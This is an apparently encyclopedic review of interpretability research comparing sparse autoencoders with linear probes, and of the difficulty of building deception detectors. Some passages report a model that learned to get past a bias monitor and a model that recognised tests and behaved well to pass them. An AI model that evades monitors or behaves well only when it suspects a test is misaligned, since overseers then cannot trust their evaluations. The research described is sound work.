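The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment didn't really test SAEs, because a sparse probe might not generalise much better than a linear one even if the SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents. In his view, the team had tested a more general idea, that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use what they understand about the latents, for example by removing the ones that look irrelevant.

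Kantamneni and colleagues had tried an automated version of this on three tasks, using a language model to rank the latents by relevance. Removing the less relevant latents improved performance modestly on two tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. The improvements were much smaller than the drop in performance on unfamiliar data, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of that drop.

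Another commenter objected that a supervised probe is bound to beat an SAE at finding a concept that people have defined, because the probe is trained on labels for that concept and an SAE's latents carry less information than the raw activations. The model might have its own concept, "schmarmful intent", that agrees with the benchmark's definition of harm 98% of the time. An SAE that found this concept would describe the model correctly but still lose the comparison. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour, and who can predict their behaviour better by understanding that idea than by insisting on the usual one. A better test would then be whether SAEs help predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

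The objection explains why a linear probe should do better on familiar data, but it is less convincing out of distribution. The probe had labels only for the training sources, and its direction was not guaranteed to work on other datasets with new disguises. The objection does show that the result provides little evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses.

One of the study's authors replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so an SAE that doesn't help with it is less useful, whatever the reason. The author would have accepted a slightly worse score, but took the large gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. That argument is stronger for single latents than for probes that use five or more, where the team's detailed results show only a small gap. The author added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment, and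 that it decided to do less work on SAEs partly because of other failures.

### Results on other tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both studies, so this one isn't fully independent. The team assembled 113 classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They concentrated on conditions where a linear probe might struggle: very little training data, few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data.

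For the first two of these conditions, they asked whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes available. They picked the best of five standard methods on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes added to the list. This sensibly guards against making SAEs look good by luck, which can happen when someone tries enough of them and reports the best test score. Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average. In the other two conditions, where validation data would mislead, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes did no better on average.

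One failure was easy to trace to a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English but didn't respond at all to the French phrase. Its AUROC fell from 0.99 on English text to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts. The latent's label would have been accurate for every English example but misleading about what the SAE had learned.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a more favourable result in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which tested ways to detect prompts related to biological weapons. On synthetic test sets, classifiers built on SAE latents did as well as or slightly better than linear probes on raw activations. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where they reached an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.90 for the probes. On prompts written by people, the probes did slightly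 better. The researchers asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

The translation results and the living-room example came from different methods, which may explain why they seem to conflict. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on extra biology text, and their classifier could draw on many latents, taking each one's highest value across all tokens in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues argued that this made the comparison uneven, because the linear probe had no equally good way to combine tokens. Taking the highest value of each raw dimension works poorly, since a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own.

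Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their tasks. SAE probes that read only the last token won 2.2% of the time. Taking the highest value of each latent across the prompt's tokens raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the standard methods could use a learned weighting of the tokens. Much of the apparent SAE advantage came from reading the whole prompt. They didn't have Anthropic's data, so they couldn't rule out that the biology task was among the minority where SAEs really win.

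### Does the result hold for newer models?

Later comparisons mostly show SAEs matching or trailing linear probes. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues compared the two on eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B. The linear probe averaged 95.6% accuracy and the SAE 94.6%. Another form of dictionary learning, which searches for the best latents separately for each input, reached 95.8%. All of these tests used familiar kinds of data, so they don't show which method generalises best.

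To study that, the researchers built artificial data with known features and tested the methods on combinations that had not occurred in training. The search method stayed about 97% accurate when it was given the true dictionary. When it used a dictionary it had learned itself, it beat the linear probe by 92% to 83% with up to 500 features, but fell behind with many more. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the search hardly helped, because the SAE's dictionary directions were wrong. This supports the explanation that SAEs learn concepts badly. It is also a reason to expect less from Smith's 2024 experiment with gradient pursuit, which kept the SAE's dictionary.

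*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) came closer to the original task, with 105,000 prompts that included harmful requests and attempts to hijack AI agents. Fomin trained classifiers on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. On Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.912 and the SAE probe 0.838. On the newer Gemma 3 27B, with an SAE from Gemma Scope 2, the SAE probe did better and was right 76.2% of the time, against 68.3% for the linear probe. But accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the cut-off between harmful and harmless. The linear probe's AUROC on Gemma was 0.920, slightly higher than on Llama, so a badly placed cut-off may explain part of the SAE probe's lead.

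Fomin also found evidence of latents for accidental patterns. Of the 50 latents with the most weight in the classifier, 28% on Llama and 44% on Gemma lost at least half their weight, or reversed direction, when Fomin left out a single dataset. But removing these latents on Llama barely changed the overall score, because other latents replaced them.

Other results are more favourable to SAEs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends SAE-based probes over probes on raw activations when compute is limited at inference. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found that the two performed about equally at detecting deception with Gemma 2 27B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a toxicity detector built directly from SAE latents. A person can trace each of its positive results to particular latents and tokens, which could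 justify using an SAE even if it is no more accurate.

The linear probe's near-perfect score has held up less well than its lead over SAEs. Fomin's linear probe on Llama scored 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 on datasets it had never seen. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests keep working on later versions of a model, but that on an independent set of prompts they flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. A cut-off chosen on one dataset also didn't transfer to another. The paper therefore advises anyone who deploys such a probe to recalibrate it and count the false alarms on their own data.

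## Where Smith thinks interpretability effort should go

### Less research on SAEs

In March 2025, the team published the probe results and announced that it was deprioritising SAE research. Smith and colleagues found the results disheartening but would not have changed direction because of them alone. Other groups had also had little success using SAEs to steer a model's behaviour or remove knowledge from it. The clear successes mostly involved simple concepts in contrived settings, such as recognising regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find useful tasks where they beat simpler methods.

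The team thought the best justification for the field's large investment in SAEs had been the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability. Since this now looked less likely, it speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in them. SAEs can still be useful even if that is right, and the team kept them in its toolkit. It encouraged research on their basic flaws, partly because it is very hard to tell which ones are fixable. One hopeful example was the Matryoshka SAE, a fairly small change to the training loss that seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. The team wanted researchers to spend less time improving reconstruction at a given sparsity, the measure it had largely used to judge its own Gated and JumpReLU designs. It planned to study what changes inside a model during further training, models that researchers deliberately train to deceive, and models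 that reason at length before answering.

Sam Marks, who had criticised the probe experiment, also disagreed about what the failures meant. He had long doubted that a complete and exact account of a model would be much more valuable than a rough one. He argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already. He accepted that anyone who saw SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety should now be much less hopeful. But he thought that SAEs losing to a linear probe counted against interpretability as a whole, since someone who uses a probe only as a classifier isn't trying to understand anything.

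Marks saw the most promise in cases where no labelled data isolates the concept of interest. Suppose human graders are right about every question in a training set. A model that gives the answer it represents as true will then behave identically to one that gives the answer the grader believes, and a probe trained on these examples could learn to detect either mechanism. Someone with even a rough understanding of the model's internals might be able to tell the two mechanisms apart.

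Marks and his colleagues had tried something similar with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies. Gender and profession were correlated in the training data, so they removed the SAE latents that appeared to track gender. Later, a simple method based on deleting words did well on the same task, which made Marks less confident that the SAE method would work in harder cases. Another commenter doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since researchers could put the same effort into creating better data.

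### SAEs as tools for exploring

In 2025 Smith and Nanda supervised a project that used SAEs to study text instead of models. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) pass each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B. For each of the SAE's 65,536 latents, they record its highest activation in the document. Most of the latents have a short label written by a language model, so the result is a long checklist of what the document contains. The documents can come from any source, including other models.

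They tested this on four tasks. The first was finding differences between collections of text, by looking for latents that fire on more documents in one collection than in the others. The baselines were language models that read pairs of documents, proposed differences and then summarised or grouped them. On collections with known differences, a language model scored how well the top latents matched the truth, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The average was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. Comparing chatbots' answers, they found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions 20 percentage points more often than nine other leading models. The baselines found smaller differences on average and cost two to eight times as much.

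The second task was finding unexpected correlations within a collection. The researchers measured how strongly two latents go together with normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

Here $p(i)$ is the share of documents on which latent $i$ fires, and $p(i,j)$ is the share on which both fire. The score is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always fire together. Suppose one latent fires on 20 of 1,000 documents, another on 10, and both on 8. The score is $\ln 40 / {-\ln 0.008}$, or about 0.76. The researchers then kept only pairs whose labels were largely unrelated, which excluded obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". They hid texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among ordinary documents. The SAE method found the combinations, but a language model sometimes missed them when the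 researchers reshuffled the documents.

For the third task, clustering, the baselines were dense embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers with no individual meanings. Dense embeddings grouped solutions to maths problems by subject, such as money or time. Keeping only the latents related to reasoning let the researchers group the solutions by how they explained the steps, but these groups were harder to describe accurately. When a language model sorted the solutions again using only the descriptions, it put between 55% and 75% of each group back in its original group, compared with over 90% for two of the three dense clusters.

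The last task was searching for texts by a property such as tone. When the researchers searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, dense embeddings returned a text about loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated itself. SAEs worked best on chat responses and similar text, which resembled their training data. Combining SAEs with the strongest baseline worked better than either alone.

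The researchers also used the method to examine the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model. They noticed a strange correlation between maths prompts and latents for "hope", which led them to answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". They found that Tulu-3 had learned to say this, especially when a problem had several parts and a named character, and sometimes said it on coding problems too. The language-model baseline had missed the correlation.

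For this use, latents only need to suggest something that a person can check by other means. They don't have to be the variables a model really computes with. Smith's December 2025 review similarly described SAEs as useful approximations for exploring and debugging, and no longer as a way to find a model's "ground truth" variables. Smith left open whether SAEs are worth the resources needed to develop them. The savings that Jiang and colleagues report don't settle this, because they are measured in tokens processed and rely on an SAE that the company Goodfire had already trained.

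Nanda's view is similar. In the discussion with Marks, he wrote that most of the impressive applications of SAEs involve discovery and generating hypotheses. The team expanded on this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a joint post that Smith also signed. They wrote that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that someone who already knows what to study does better to build a dataset. They mentioned a partial exception, in which SAEs detected personal information better than other classifiers, though not on English text alone.

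### Does deception correspond to anything inside a model?

It is difficult to build a dataset for detecting deception. Smith had worked on this problem before the probe results came out. In February 2025, Angelou and Smith distinguished two ways of describing a model in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*. Calling a model deceptive attributes beliefs and aims to it, which they call an intentional description. Interpretability researchers mostly produce algorithmic descriptions of the directions and circuits that compute an output. A detector that relies on these algorithmic descriptions has to infer the model's intentions from them.

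This is easy if there is a "simple correspondence", where one internal variable matches one intentional state. Refusal is an example, because researchers have found a direction that reliably triggers it and can replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction. Angelou and Smith thought that many interpretability plans rest on the unstated assumption that deception will work the same way, and they described several ways it might not.

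Deception might be built from simpler states that each have their own variable, with no single variable for deception as a whole. A model might also have several overlapping mechanisms and use different ones depending on how someone phrases a question, so a detector that recognised only one would miss the rest. The hardest possibility is that deception is tacit, in the sense of Smith's 2024 essay. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, patterns called gliders travel across the grid, although gliders aren't part of the rules. Deception could emerge from a model's computation in a similar way. Looking for its location would then be like the mistake made by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's imagined visitor to Oxford, who sees all the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

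Angelou and Smith don't show which of these is true of language models. They suggest studying the abilities that strategic deception probably needs, such as modelling the user, modelling oneself and hiding one's reasoning. Models use many of these abilities often enough for researchers to collect examples, whereas training a detector on successful scheming would require waiting until a model had schemed successfully. If the abilities themselves are tacit, Angelou and Smith don't know what their research programme should be.

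In later comments, Smith conceded that the post was possibly over-confident and that a simple correspondence might just hold for deception. Smith had mainly been thinking of attempts to find "the deception circuit" or "the deception representation". Using a supervised probe might not require solving the problem, because a researcher can fit the probe to labelled examples without knowing how its direction relates to the model's intentions. But someone has to define lying to label those examples, and whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.

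### The missing examples of strategic deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve an outcome. Labelling strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do, whereas people in the harmful-intent experiment could label a prompt by reading what the user wanted.

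Wrong labels can make a bad detector look good. Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive, but 90 of them are role-play. A probe that detects only role-play will flag 90 of the 100 and miss all 10 deceptive ones.

Deception is strategic only when the deceiver acts because of what another will believe, as when a poker player bluffs. A stick insect's camouflage and an opossum's instinct to play dead also fool predators, but they aren't strategic. In one earlier experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to get past the monitor by describing the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to conceal its bias, or it might have acquired a habit. Smith and his co-authors suspect a habit because the training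 was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further experiments.

**Is role-play deception?** One prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all the documents were safe, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described the agent's stiff posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. So Gemini can recognise that the scenario is artificial, though this doesn't prove that it was treating the scenario as fiction when it answered.

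The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They think this prompt really changed Gemini's belief, which would make its claim to be Qwen honest. Ordinary questioning rarely got Gemini to drop the claim, although strong evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak could. With the MASK characters, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect as the original prompt, which suggests that it was not just following instructions.

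Smith and colleagues follow Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. An observer can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety and work out its beliefs from its actions. It is much less clear what a chatbot wants, if anything, and in an ordinary conversation its only actions are further statements, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting statements it believes.

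They consider five ways around the problem. One is to detect any statement the model knows to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Such statements are easier to produce, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether fiction counts. Another is to label an example as deceptive when the model states its intention in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They consider these labels sound for the models of the time, whose most sophisticated deception relied on written reasoning. But any deception the model didn't state there would be labelled honest, so a detector that only recognises incriminating words could get a perfect score.

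Researchers can also train a belief into a model by fine-tuning it on invented documents, but checking whether the model really holds the belief is as hard as it is with any other model. Studying agents that take real actions gives better evidence of what they believe. The authors are optimistic about this approach, although realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations for the agents' behavior. A detector trained on simple deception might also work on strategic deception. The authors don't rule this out, but without good examples of strategic deception nobody could show that it did, and a company would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of an alarm.

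Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working probe, because a probe can generalise only if something inside the model is consistently different when it deceives. In the easy case, the model has a feature that is active whenever it lies, or one that tracks whether statements are true. At the other extreme is a hypothetical model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might look deceptive, but one couldn't tell which from how the table stores them. Tacit deception falls between these extremes.

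This is close to the situation Marks had in mind, where labelled data can't isolate the concept. Interpretability may have an advantage over probes in training a detector here, but not in testing one, because any method, even one based on a detailed understanding of the model, needs trustworthy examples to show that it works.

### The case for pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025, the team had given up full reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose a long-term safety goal (a "North Star") and then find a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that tracks progress towards it. It advises them to start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought, and to try complicated ones only if those fail.

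The post's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not do better. The direction may also have contained concepts related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour itself. The team doubted this but thought it was important to check.

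The team judged its own work by the same standard. It spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction and sparsity, and later decided that it had learned far more from practical tasks. But proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark and fail on real strategic deception. The team therefore wrote that it would be reasonable to postpone work on lie detection until better examples exist, and referred readers to the paper by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda.

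Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of full understanding in a personal post the same month, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao mainly objects that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, especially since future AI may be very different from today's models. Gao also thinks researchers can measure their progress toward full understanding. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though it had to train new models designed to be easier to interpret. Gao admits that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding.

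A sceptical commenter replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head. Even someone answering one question at a time would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that could invalidate the answer. The commenter still wanted ambitious interpretability work to continue, and the DeepMind team regarded it as one bet among several.

Gao's programme looks for circuits, which Smith suggested in 2024 may be more basic than features, so Smith's case against the strong feature hypothesis doesn't count directly against it. Smith's argument about tacit representation is a more serious problem for the programme, because researchers could understand every circuit and still not know which of them, if any, amount to an intention to deceive.

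The field has not settled on either approach. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six current orientations. In a 2026 ICML paper with Jiang and colleagues, Smith argues for applying interpretability tools to the text that models learn from and produce, a further direction that they consider neglected.
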